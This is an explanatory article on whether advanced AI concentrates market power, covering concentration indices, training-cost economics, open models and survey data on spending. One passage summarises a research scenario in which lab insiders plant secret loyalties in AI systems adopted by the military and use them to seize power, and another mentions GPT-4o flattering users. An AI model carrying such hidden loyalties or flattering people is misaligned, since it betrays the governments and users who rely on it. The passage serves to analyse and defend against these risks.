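# Will advanced AI concentrate dangerous market power in a few firms?

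## What is market power in AI, and why might it be dangerous?

Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices, worsen terms or shut out rivals without losing most of its customers. Economists have long studied it in railways, oil and telephones, and since about 2023 they and competition authorities have asked whether a few companies are gaining it in artificial intelligence. The Vatican and AI safety researchers have also written about this concern, and some of the researchers fear that control of very capable AI could turn into control of governments. Others answer that new firms keep entering the field, that prices keep falling, and that a company without an army is unlikely to gain that kind of political power.

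The AI supply chain has several layers, each with its own leading firms. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture chips. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes TSMC as the main supplier to AI hardware firms such as Nvidia, which leads in designing the processors that AI runs on. Amazon leads in cloud computing, which includes renting out compute, the processing capacity for training and running models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In applications, the last layer, Microsoft has a strong position because it can add AI to office software that companies already use.

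Some firms operate at several layers. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and builds them into Gmail. Economists call this vertical integration, and it can benefit customers because an integrated firm does not add a separate markup at each layer. But the firm can also use its control of a needed input or sales channel to shut out rivals, which is called foreclosure.

### Concentration is not yet power

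Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms make most of the sales in a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first firm's market share in per cent, s₂ is the second's, and so on for all n firms. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. US agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. A market of equal firms exceeds that threshold only if it has five or fewer.

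Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so the result depends heavily on who counts as one firm. *Concentrating Intelligence*, by the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024), cites an estimate for the end of 2023 that gave OpenAI 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. Those three shares alone contribute 1,521 + 900 + 49 = 2,470 points. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and counting the two as one supplier raises the figure to 4,810.

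Even a very high HHI does not prove market power. Suppose two companies each make half the sales of AI models, for an HHI of 5,000. If business customers can switch supplier in an afternoon, and a third company with a good model can enter at any time, a seller that raises its price by 20% loses most of its business. Now suppose that customers have built years of software and habits around their supplier, and that newcomers cannot get chips. The seller could then raise its price by 20% and lose almost no customers. The HHI is 5,000 in both cases, but the markets differ in contestability, meaning how easily new or smaller firms can enter a market and displace its leaders.

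Competition among AI labs appears to have grown after 2023. Korinek and Vipra report that by November 2024, 16 labs had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months.

However, a market can stop being contestable. Some markets are natural monopolies, which one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more. In others, a small lead helps a firm gain a larger one until it holds most of the market, which is called tipping. Leading firms can also absorb their challengers. In an acqui-hire, a company hires a start-up's key staff, and often licenses its technology, without buying the firm. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection alongside a $650 million licensing deal. Open-weight models make markets more contestable, since others can download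 their trained parameters and run them without the developer's permission.

### Higher prices and lock-in

The standard danger of market power is that customers pay too much and cannot leave. AI companies commonly charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and many also offer a flat-fee subscription. Korinek and Vipra point out that flat fees discourage people from signing up with several suppliers, and that inertia then protects the market leader.

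*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models how high AI prices affect the economy of a small country that imports AI from a foreign seller, so that the fees leave the country. Firms that adopt AI need fewer workers of certain kinds. Those workers crowd into other sectors and their wages fall. The paper looks for conditions under which a higher AI price hurts these workers, a result it calls "double harm". On the usual reasoning, a higher price should help them, much as a tariff helps workers who compete with imports.

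The simplest version of the model has two goods, A and B, sold at fixed world prices, and only B's producers use AI. A higher AI price raises the unskilled wage if B spends more on skilled labour, relative to unskilled labour, than A does, and lowers it if B spends relatively less. B's mix of labour changes as AI gets cheaper. At moderate prices, AI mostly replaces unskilled work, so B becomes the sector that relies more on skilled labour, and further price cuts lower the unskilled wage. At very low prices, AI replaces skilled work too, and B again becomes the sector that relies more on unskilled labour. If the seller then uses its market power to raise the price, B shrinks and employs fewer unskilled workers, so the people who lost from the arrival of AI lose again from its higher price.

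A fuller version adds competing firms that can enter the AI-using sector. A usage fee raises the cost of every unit they sell, while an access fee keeps some of them from entering, which leaves consumers with less variety. A monopolist typically charges both fees, and if a regulator caps one, the monopolist recovers the money through the other. Above a certain usage fee, firms would rather employ people, so the most the monopolist can charge for usage depends on what displaced workers could earn elsewhere.

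This theoretical work identifies conditions for the harm but does not estimate its size. It fits countries that import their AI better than it fits the United States, although Athey and Scott Morton argue that it also approximates a country whose AI profits remain concentrated. Economists do not agree that cheap AI is always better for workers. *Price of Intelligence* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper using US data, finds that a company that values both profit and general welfare should price closer to cost. But a company concerned above all with labour-market stability should temporarily charge more than the profit-maximising price, especially if its AI may displace low-income workers. Much depends on whether the rest of the economy can employ those workers productively.

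### Control over the direction of technology

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson (2023), in *Power and Progress*, are more concerned with what AI companies build than with the price of AI. They argue that technology has no fixed path and that people with power choose one. Their main historical case is early industrial Britain, where output grew for decades before most workers saw much of the gain. Employers used machines to replace and discipline workers, and wages rose broadly only once unions, a wider vote and new kinds of work gave workers some leverage. They see a similar choice in AI, where a few rich companies are trying to automate human work when they could be building tools that make people more productive.

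The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the large companies' control of data, compute and distribution lets them set the terms on which everyone else encounters AI. It also argues that talk of imminent superintelligence helps these companies fend off regulation.

More competitors might not help. Ten labs racing to automate the same jobs would take technology in the same direction as two. Acemoglu concedes in an earlier paper, *Harms of AI*, that promoting competition may not be enough to contain the damage. Market power makes the problem worse by giving a few executives the money and standing to set the agenda, but investors and governments that want automation would still steer technology toward it if no firm had market power.

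The danger also depends on how much AI matters to the economy. Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that generative AI would add only 0.07% a year to growth over the coming decade. Korinek and Vipra remark that, if so, concentration in AI would matter little in economic history. The estimate was based on what AI could do at the time.

### Many users, one point of failure

A bank, a hospital and a power company may all rely on the same model without knowing it. If that model has a security flaw or a hidden bias, or goes offline, all of them are affected at once. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 devoted a section to this risk and market concentration. It noted that three companies controlled 67% of cloud computing. It also identified a large gap in the evidence, the lack of an established method for modelling how such a failure would spread.

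The 2026 edition has no such section, and the systemic risks it covers are those to labour markets and human autonomy. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that they narrowed the scope to risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities, so the omission does not retract the earlier concern. Their chapter on risk management still covers the failure risk, and adds that separately developed models may process information in similar ways and share the same weaknesses. If so, buying from two suppliers protects a customer less than it seems to.

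*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee identified dependence on a few suppliers of models and infrastructure as a possible threat to the financial system. Even if each bank chooses its supplier sensibly, no single bank can see the shared dependency from the inside or remove it through its own controls.

This danger requires concentration but not market power. A widely used model can fail everywhere at once even if it is sold at cost by a company that could not raise its price, or if it is a free open-weight model.

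### Responsibility and manipulation

The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a doctrinal note on AI, holds that only people can bear full moral responsibility, so someone must answer for each decision that people make with AI. Complex systems make that person hard to identify. The note warns that when a few powerful companies also control the mainstream applications, they could exploit the difficulty of assigning responsibility for their own gain, to steer public opinion for the benefit of an industry, or to manipulate the democratic process. It also warns that the value AI creates might go only to those large companies rather than to the businesses that use it.

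The note describes the problem clearly but offers little remedy. Santa Clara University's *Antiqua et Nova*, a commentary on the note, calls the observation about concentrated power valid and asks what anyone is supposed to do about it.

In the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the Pope repeatedly attacked the concentration of power and data in so few private hands and called for outside regulation, according to PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*. He signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers. A co-founder of Anthropic spoke at the launch.

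A company that answers questions for hundreds of millions of people could plausibly shift their opinions by slanting its answers. We would need evidence, rather than a moral argument, to know how much it could do so before users noticed or rivals exposed it.

### From market share to political power

The most far-reaching claim is that commercial leadership in AI could turn into political control. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warned that AI could centralise decisions in a few companies more than ever before. Several more things would have to happen before those companies controlled a state.

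Korinek and Vipra give the most direct argument that market power in AI could be dangerous. Leading labs say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any cognitive task a human can. If a lab succeeds, its model could do work in every occupation, and the market for models would be the whole economy. Concentration in that market would then give its leaders unprecedented power, in politics as well as in business. Korinek and Vipra call this vision speculative, and they do not spell out how market concentration would lead to political power. Enormous revenue does not by itself make judges and soldiers obey a company. Standard Oil was very rich, but the US Supreme Court broke it up in 1911.

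Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) try to supply the missing step in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and those others could refuse. Advanced AI might remove that check. For a company the route would run roughly like this:

1. A lab, or a few people at its top, gains sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, cyberattack, persuasion or weapons design.
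2. AI takes over the work of the lab's staff, so fewer people are in a position to object or leak.
3. The government and the armed forces adopt the lab's systems, in which insiders may have planted a secret loyalty to themselves.
4. The insiders use those systems, at a moment of their choosing, to take control.

The third step looks the weakest, because armed forces can test what they buy and can buy from several suppliers. However, researchers do not yet have reliable ways to find a well-hidden loyalty in an AI system. Davidson and his co-authors propose audits to look for hidden loyalties. They also propose rules requiring AI systems to obey the law, and shared access to the strongest models.

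Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that citizens could lose their influence over the state without a coup. They argue that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work and AI companies pay most of the tax, that need fades, much as it does in states that live on oil revenue. The companies can then use their money to buy influence over law and culture, which makes it easier to replace more people. Market share matters little here, because a hundred competing AI firms could produce the same result. Competition would even speed it up, since whoever keeps slower and costlier humans in charge falls behind. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, likewise class the concentration of power as a systemic risk that can emerge without anyone intending it.

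One counterargument is that rival labs check one another. A lab cannot easily overpower a society in which four other labs have models about as good and could use them to detect its attacks or expose its propaganda. Korinek and Vipra calculated that in November 2024 the top model had only a 55% chance of giving a better answer than the second-best model in a direct comparison.

This protection depends on how close the labs are in capability, which sales figures do not show. If ten AI companies each had 10% of sales, the HHI would be 1,000, which would not worry any competition authority. But if one of them had a much stronger system that it used only internally, it might still be able to do things the other nine could not prevent. Bengio and colleagues state that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those the public can use. Such a lead could also grow, because better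 internal models speed up work on the next ones. The gap between the best lab and the second best therefore matters more for the political danger than market share does.

Competition can also discourage testing. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful one. Korinek and Vipra accept that less competition may be necessary if AI becomes dangerous enough.

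Critics of the coup scenario also point out that the state can tax a company, prosecute its managers and seize its computers. Recent events support them. Anthropic has been fighting the Trump administration in court over access to its technology (PBS). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security concern, which is close to the worry about secret loyalties.

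But the same case can make a government look like the greater danger. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. A head of state already commands an army and a police force, but their members can refuse orders. AI could provide personnel who never would. Davidson and his co-authors treat both political leaders and company executives as possible plotters, and the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 also warned of control "by a few companies or governments". Merging the leading labs into one national project would end the rivalry between them and put their combined work under a single executive.

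### What the companies say

The leading developers acknowledge the problem to different degrees. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-minded project that comes close to AGI first, which would leave one fewer rival. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, argues much as *AI-Enabled Coups* does that seizing power used to require the cooperation of many people. It tells Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power even if Anthropic itself asks. Google's AI principles, revised in 2025, refer to a "vibrant ecosystem" in which others can build, but do not mention concentrated power. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that open models would keep power from gathering in a small number of companies. A year later, he wrote in a letter on "personal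 superintelligence" that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

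## Why might AI end up with few suppliers, and what works against it?

The number of companies that can build frontier models depends largely on what the models cost and how many customers share that cost. In a September 2023 draft, Korinek and Vipra described a market led by OpenAI, whose GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By their revision of November 2024, that lead had gone and they described fierce competition. Elon Musk's xAI had put a model in the top three 17 months after its founding, which they took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. They still saw a strong tendency towards concentration, because the cost structure that favours large suppliers had not changed.

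### Training is expensive and use is cheap

A developer pays most of the cost of a model before it has any customers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute Google used to train Gemini Ultra in 2023. Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular job, costs much less, and each use costs very little. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens of GPT-4o's output, which was probably close to what they cost to produce. A company can therefore double its sales without doubling its training budget. The same model can also edit text, check computer code and plan holidays, so the developer can spread the cost of training across customers in many trades.

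An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that training a competitive model costs $1 billion and that each unit of use costs another $1. If n equal firms each train a model and together sell Q units, the average cost of a unit is:

average cost = $1 + (n × $1 billion) / Q

| Total demand | One firm | Two equal firms | Ten equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion units | $2.00 | $3.00 | $11.00 |
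| 100 billion units | $1.01 | $1.02 | $1.10 |

Supply from one firm is cheapest in both rows, so both markets are natural monopolies in the strict sense. But while supply from ten firms costs more than five times as much in the small market, it costs only nine cents more in the large one, which most customers would gladly pay for a choice of ten suppliers.

The outcome therefore depends on whether training costs outgrow demand. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. Suppose training costs keep tripling from $1 billion, while demand only doubles each year from 100 billion units. After five years, a model costs $243 billion to train and customers buy 3.2 trillion units. One firm could supply them at an average cost of about $1.08 per unit, but ten firms sharing the market would average $1.76. If demand also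 tripled every year, the averages would stay at $1.01 for one firm and $1.10 for ten. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear which will grow faster. Better models attract more customers, and training costs cannot outgrow the economy forever.

### Compute, data and talent

Even a newcomer with enough money may be unable to buy the chips it needs. Chips are scarce and come from very few companies, and Korinek and Vipra expected compute to remain a bottleneck for years.

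Developers are also running short of good public text, and many publishers no longer let them collect it. By one count, 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's web crawlers. Google can train on material from YouTube, and Meta can train on material from Facebook and Instagram. Companies with a lot of data restrict what outsiders can collect from their sites. Developers can generate synthetic data instead, but this takes more compute.

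Good researchers want to work in places with plenty of compute and other good researchers. A new lab usually has to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders. Universities cannot easily train enough new researchers, because they are losing the people who would teach them. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

### How a lead could grow

Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, each hoping to outlast the others. Eventually most gave up, and the survivors earned monopoly profits.

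AI only partly resembles those platforms. Facebook becomes more useful when a user's friends join, but a ChatGPT user gains little from other people's subscriptions. In both markets, users are slow to switch suppliers and companies can learn from their users' data.

Zhang and Zhang (2026) model this learning in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*. A slightly better model attracts more users, whose feedback improves it further, while older data gradually loses its value. If labs learn from new data fast enough relative to this decay, any small lead grows until one firm dominates, even without predatory pricing or barriers to entry. If they learn more slowly, several firms can stay level. In either case, a leader that stops improving its model quickly loses its advantage, because customers compare models with one another. Zhang and Zhang's simulations show that the mechanism works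 within their model, but not that real labs learn fast enough for it to apply.

A lab's use of its own models to speed up AI research may be a stronger reason for the market to tip toward one firm. In late 2024, AI already produced more than a quarter of Google's new code. Korinek and Vipra argue that the leading lab could keep extending its lead unless further progress becomes harder too quickly. The extreme case would be a model that could improve itself without human help. Competition for customers would not stop this feedback loop, because a lab can use a model for research without selling it.

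Vertical integration can protect a lead in other ways. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was developing competing models, so it could have withheld compute from OpenAI. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* objects to deals in which a cloud company supplies compute in return for a stake in a lab. Such deals tie the most promising labs to the companies they might otherwise displace. They also give a new lab compute it could not otherwise afford, so a deal can help one challenger enter the market while making entry harder for others.

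### Why low prices may not last

Fierce competition can lead to concentration. In the larger market in the example, two firms each sell 50 billion units at the break-even price of $1.02. If one cuts its price to $1.015 and wins every customer, it makes a profit of $500 million. The other has already spent $1 billion on training and cannot get it back, so it is better off selling at any price above $1 than selling nothing. The two undercut each other until the price reaches $1, and neither recovers any of its training cost.

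In what economists call Bertrand competition, firms selling the same product undercut each other until the price only covers the cost of supplying it. Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market of late 2024 was close to this, since the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. An investor who expected this to continue would not fund another model unless they expected the other labs to drop out first. Firms can sometimes keep prices higher because their products differ, or because none of them has enough chips to serve the whole market.

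West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion in 2026. She also cited Morgan Stanley's projection that the large technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half that much cash. People often compare this spending to US railroad construction. Fortune (2026) counts three railroad booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, with spending peaking at nearly 5% of GDP.

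In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a railroad-style bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The warning fits the cost example. Trained models and data centres still exist after a crash, and a company with profits from advertising or office software can afford to wait out the downturn or buy them, while a lab that depends on its next funding round cannot. But the largest companies also spend the most on AI, so a crash would hurt them too.

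Open-weight models that people have already downloaded would survive a bust. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that these could become useful "stranded assets" for later innovators, if regulation supports them. The paper is otherwise pessimistic, because it finds that the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier infrastructure booms are missing this time.

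### The case against a natural monopoly

Goldstein and Salib's *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), an essay for the Minnesota Law Review, argues that training costs look large only in isolation. They estimate that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion, compared with roughly $5 billion to serve ChatGPT's users and more than $13 billion in revenue for OpenAI in 2025. Those figures would put AI in the second row of the table. But as Korinek and Vipra note, estimates of training cost usually leave out trial runs, and a lab has to pay for a new model soon after finishing the last. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the frontier labs are losing a great deal of money, but attribute the losses mostly to investment in research and growth.

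They give three reasons: followers can catch up cheaply, AI labs no longer depend on user data, and a little market power encourages innovation.

Each further improvement in AI performance takes several times more compute than the last, so a follower that spends far less on training may have a model only slightly worse than the leader's. Researchers also keep finding better methods, which halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months. Goldstein and Salib imagine railroads whose track became cheaper at the same rate. A second company could wait a few years, build a parallel line for a fraction of the price and compete on fares.

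Goldstein and Salib's main example is the Chinese lab DeepSeek. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train and was the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek published V3, a much better model, and put its training cost at just over $5 million. If the cost of matching GPT-4 had followed the trend of halving every eight months, it would still have been about $16 million by then. Critics objected that DeepSeek's figure left out the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure left out research costs too, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's work without paying for that research again.

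Following gets cheaper the longer a lab waits. At the eight-month rate, a lab copying a $1 billion model would pay about $600 million after six months and $125 million after two years. A model two years behind the frontier may be good enough for a company that sorts invoices, but it would be little use to a lab trying to catch a leader whose own models are speeding up its research.

Goldstein and Salib's point about user data applies directly to Zhang and Zhang's model. Labs now make much of their progress through reinforcement learning, where a model attempts hard problems and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. This requires engineers who can build good problems and virtual practice environments, but hardly any user data. Relying too much on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when GPT-4o began to flatter people. Goldstein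 and Salib concede that user data may matter again for work that is hard to simulate, such as an electrician's. If so, companies whose AI agents already work alongside people in many trades would have an advantage.

The argument about innovation draws on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, economists who shared the 2025 Nobel prize. Companies innovate most when they face enough competition to need new products but can still profit from them. A frontier lab that can charge high prices for a few months, until followers catch up, can recover its training cost and has a reason to build the next model. This would solve the problem of the price war. On this argument, the leaders do have some market power, but it is temporary and useful.

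Goldstein and Salib imagine a 2045 in which four AI companies have automated 6% of the world economy. Each takes in $10 trillion a year but keeps only about 1% as profit, because competition holds prices close to cost. The companies would have almost no power over prices but would still be immensely powerful in other ways.

The essay covers only the market for models. Goldstein and Salib agree that chips and cloud computing look considerably more concentrated, and they leave out the effects of vertical integration. Even a lab with strong competitors can pay most of its income to a chip or cloud supplier that faces little competition.

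### Open models

In May 2023 a Google researcher argued in a leaked memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat". The weights of Meta's LLaMA model had leaked that March, and hobbyists were adapting the model on cheap hardware and sharing their improvements. The researcher doubted that people would pay for a restricted model when free ones were nearly as good.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, added a political argument for open models: he expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and thought it dangerous for a few companies to control them. DeepSeek strengthened the case for open models in January 2025, when it released the weights of its reasoning model R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether labs would need so many chips. Supporters of open models can also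 point to Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released in 2026.

The memo was right that others would catch up with any particular model, but wrong to expect that people would not pay for a better one. Goldstein and Salib describe open models as about six months behind the frontier, and customers still pay for frontier models.

Meta no longer releases its main models openly. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 through its own apps and a paid interface, without downloadable weights. Korinek and Vipra's explanation of Meta's earlier openness makes this change unsurprising. Meta earned its money from advertising, so a free model did not undercut its business, and its first Llama model was too weak to attract attention without being open. Even then, Meta's licence excluded companies with 700 million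 or more monthly users, which kept large social networks from benefiting. Meta had less reason to give away a frontier model once it hoped to sell one.

Other companies have filled much of the gap. OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025 while keeping its flagship closed, and Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. But the developer can decline to release the next one, and the old model competes less effectively with the leaders' models every month.

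Openness can also help an incumbent keep its customers. Xu and colleagues model a developer that sells to a company building an application, with a competing developer due to arrive later. They define openness broadly, to include documentation and tools as well as weights. The application company gets better at adapting the incumbent's model as it uses it, and some of that skill would be lost if it switched. The incumbent can respond in three ways:

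- When the company learns little from use, the incumbent opens its model fully, charges a high fee while it can, and lets the customer leave when the competitor arrives.
- When learning matters more, the incumbent keeps the high fee but restricts openness, because published tools would also make the competitor's model easier to adopt.
- When learning matters a great deal, the incumbent charges a low fee and opens its model further, though not completely. The customer uses the model heavily and builds up so much experience with it that leaving no longer pays.

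A law requiring full openness could therefore backfire by making the competitor so attractive that the incumbent gives up on keeping the customer and raises its fee at once. The customer might then invest less in adapting the model, and the loss could outweigh the later benefit of easier switching. The problem can disappear if the customer's experience carries over to other models. The result is theoretical, with no estimate of how often real companies are in this position. It suggests that a customer who wants to stay independent should build skills and tests that work with any model, even when its present supplier is cheap and fairly open.

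### Safety rules as a fixed cost

Safety regulation can favour large companies because, as with training costs, they can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. Suppose a law costs every developer $20 million a year in tests, documents and lawyers. A company with $20 billion in sales would spend 0.1% of its revenue on this, while one with $40 million would spend half.

Some critics think the leading labs want rules that would hold back their competitors. LeCun accused Anthropic in November 2025 of frightening people so that regulators would drive open models out of existence. When frontier labs called for restraint in September 2026, Blackman (2026) asked in *AI slow-down?* whether they were concerned about safety or about slowing their competitors. A lab can sincerely believe in a danger and also profit from rules against it, so its motives matter less than how much the rules cost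 smaller companies.

California and New York wrote their laws with this objection in mind. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. With the hypothetical $20 million compliance cost, no company above the threshold would pay more than 4% of its revenue, and most start-ups would pay nothing. Under SB 53, a smaller company that trains a model with enough compute still has to publish some information and report serious incidents, but the cost of doing so is tiny compared with the cost of training such a model.

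The objection has more force against stricter or broader rules. Korinek and Vipra worry that the EU AI Act's documentation and risk-management requirements could burden small developers most, although its transparency rules may also help newcomers understand established models. Open models pose a harder problem, because a government might reasonably forbid anyone to release the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model, which would remove one of the main checks on the leading labs. Exempting small companies would not help, because a small company's model can be just as dangerous once it is public.

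### Four possible markets

In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) reduces much of this argument to two uncertainties: how much capital a company needs to build a competitive model, and how far models become commodities that customers can swap for one another. Together they give four scenarios.

| | Models become commodities | Models stay different |
|---|---|---|
| Low capital barriers | Generic AI: many companies sell cheap, similar models, much like medicines whose patents have expired | Specialized Frontiers: different companies lead in different fields, helped by their own data and knowledge of an industry |
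| High capital barriers | Brent Crude AI: models are as alike as barrels of oil, but only giant companies can afford to produce them | Big AI: each generation needs more compute, data and capital, and a few large companies keep the best models |

The fast followers that Goldstein and Salib describe lead towards Generic AI, at least for customers who can wait a few months. The feedback loops that Korinek and Vipra describe lead towards Big AI. Funcas' *The AI Gold Rush* (2026) describes something closer to Brent Crude, in which differences between models are shrinking but only firms that can sustain massive investment can compete. The price war in the cost example is most dangerous in that scenario, because companies have huge costs to recover and nothing distinctive to sell.

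Gahntz thinks that only Big AI, the scenario in which the frontier labs can earn oligopoly profits, would justify their very high valuations. Investors have therefore bet heavily on it. But all four scenarios carry a risk of excessive concentration somewhere in the supply chain. Even in Generic AI, where no developer has much power over its customers, the models need chips and data centres, whose providers do well in every scenario.

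## Is the AI market concentrating or becoming more competitive?

According to the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of developers offering language models for work such as reasoning and coding rose from nine in January 2024 to 47 by April 2026. Over the same period, the number of language models on sale rose from 22 to 453, and their quality-adjusted price fell by nearly 80%.

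The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also counts the developers whose models give the best performance available at their price. That number rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually keeps its place for only a few months. Newcomers can evidently match the leaders on quality and price. But these counts leave out sales, so a developer with ten customers counts as much as OpenAI. The OECD notes that market share data are hard to get.

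### New entrants and falling prices

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, come closer to measuring sales. They used daily data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of models, to count the tokens each model processed from January 2025. They checked many of the results against Microsoft's Azure cloud records of what each business customer used between July 2023 and June 2025. They compared the models' quality using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

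Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen roughly a thousandfold, and they kept that estimate in the version they published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. The OECD's 80% drop is only a fivefold fall, but its index covers language models as a whole and starts after much of the sharp drop of 2023. Neither figure measures what a typical company spends on AI. The average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, because they moved to better models as those became affordable. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, also use far more tokens per task than chatbots do.

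The leaders changed often. The ten most-used models of December 2025 had only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in the year.

However, nearly all the new entrants made open models. The number of developers on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, and 75 of those 85 made open models. The number selling closed models had stayed at 10 since April. Open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same test scores but consistently accounted for less than 30% of tokens, so customers apparently chose closed models for qualities that the tests did not measure.

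That last figure is out of date. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter that could be traced to a named model.

### Who gets the money

Spending by large companies, by contrast, is becoming more concentrated. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* estimates how these companies divide their spending on APIs, the interfaces through which their software uses a model. Between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's share rose from 40% to 55% and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Counting only these three firms, the HHI rose from 2,770 to 4,067. The remaining 5% of the market in 2026 could add at most 25 points.

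Menlo Ventures' older report *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) gave OpenAI half of the market at the end of 2023, which means an HHI of at least 2,500. Its mid-2025 shares give an HHI between 2,130 and 2,300. The comparison is rough, because Menlo described some of those shares as usage rather than spending, but it suggests that the market became less concentrated while others caught up with OpenAI, then more concentrated than before as Anthropic pulled ahead. A market can therefore be highly concentrated soon after its leader has been displaced.

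Menlo invests in Anthropic, and its survey is small. The survey covered 400 US decision-makers responsible for over $4 billion of AI spending, according to *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha). That spending is about 2% of the $177 billion a year that Menlo estimates companies spend on using AI.

In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey that looked ahead to 2026, the rival investor a16z gave OpenAI about 56% of large companies' spending on models. The venture capital firm polled 100 executives and is an investor in OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Each investor's survey put the company it had backed in first place. OpenAI's 56% would by itself give an HHI of 3,136, so both surveys indicate that spending is highly concentrated, even though they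 differ on who leads.

Ramp, which handles payments for other businesses, can see what its customers buy. Its index covers more than 85,000 US businesses, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), by Ramp's chief economist Kharazian, reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least half of the paying businesses must have bought from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

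These payments also show Anthropic in the lead, as Menlo found, but by only four percentage points. They cannot confirm the split of 55% to 31%, because a business that spends $20 a month counts as much as one that spends $2 million. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from this group, so a few hundred large customers could give Anthropic a much bigger lead in revenue than in number of customers.

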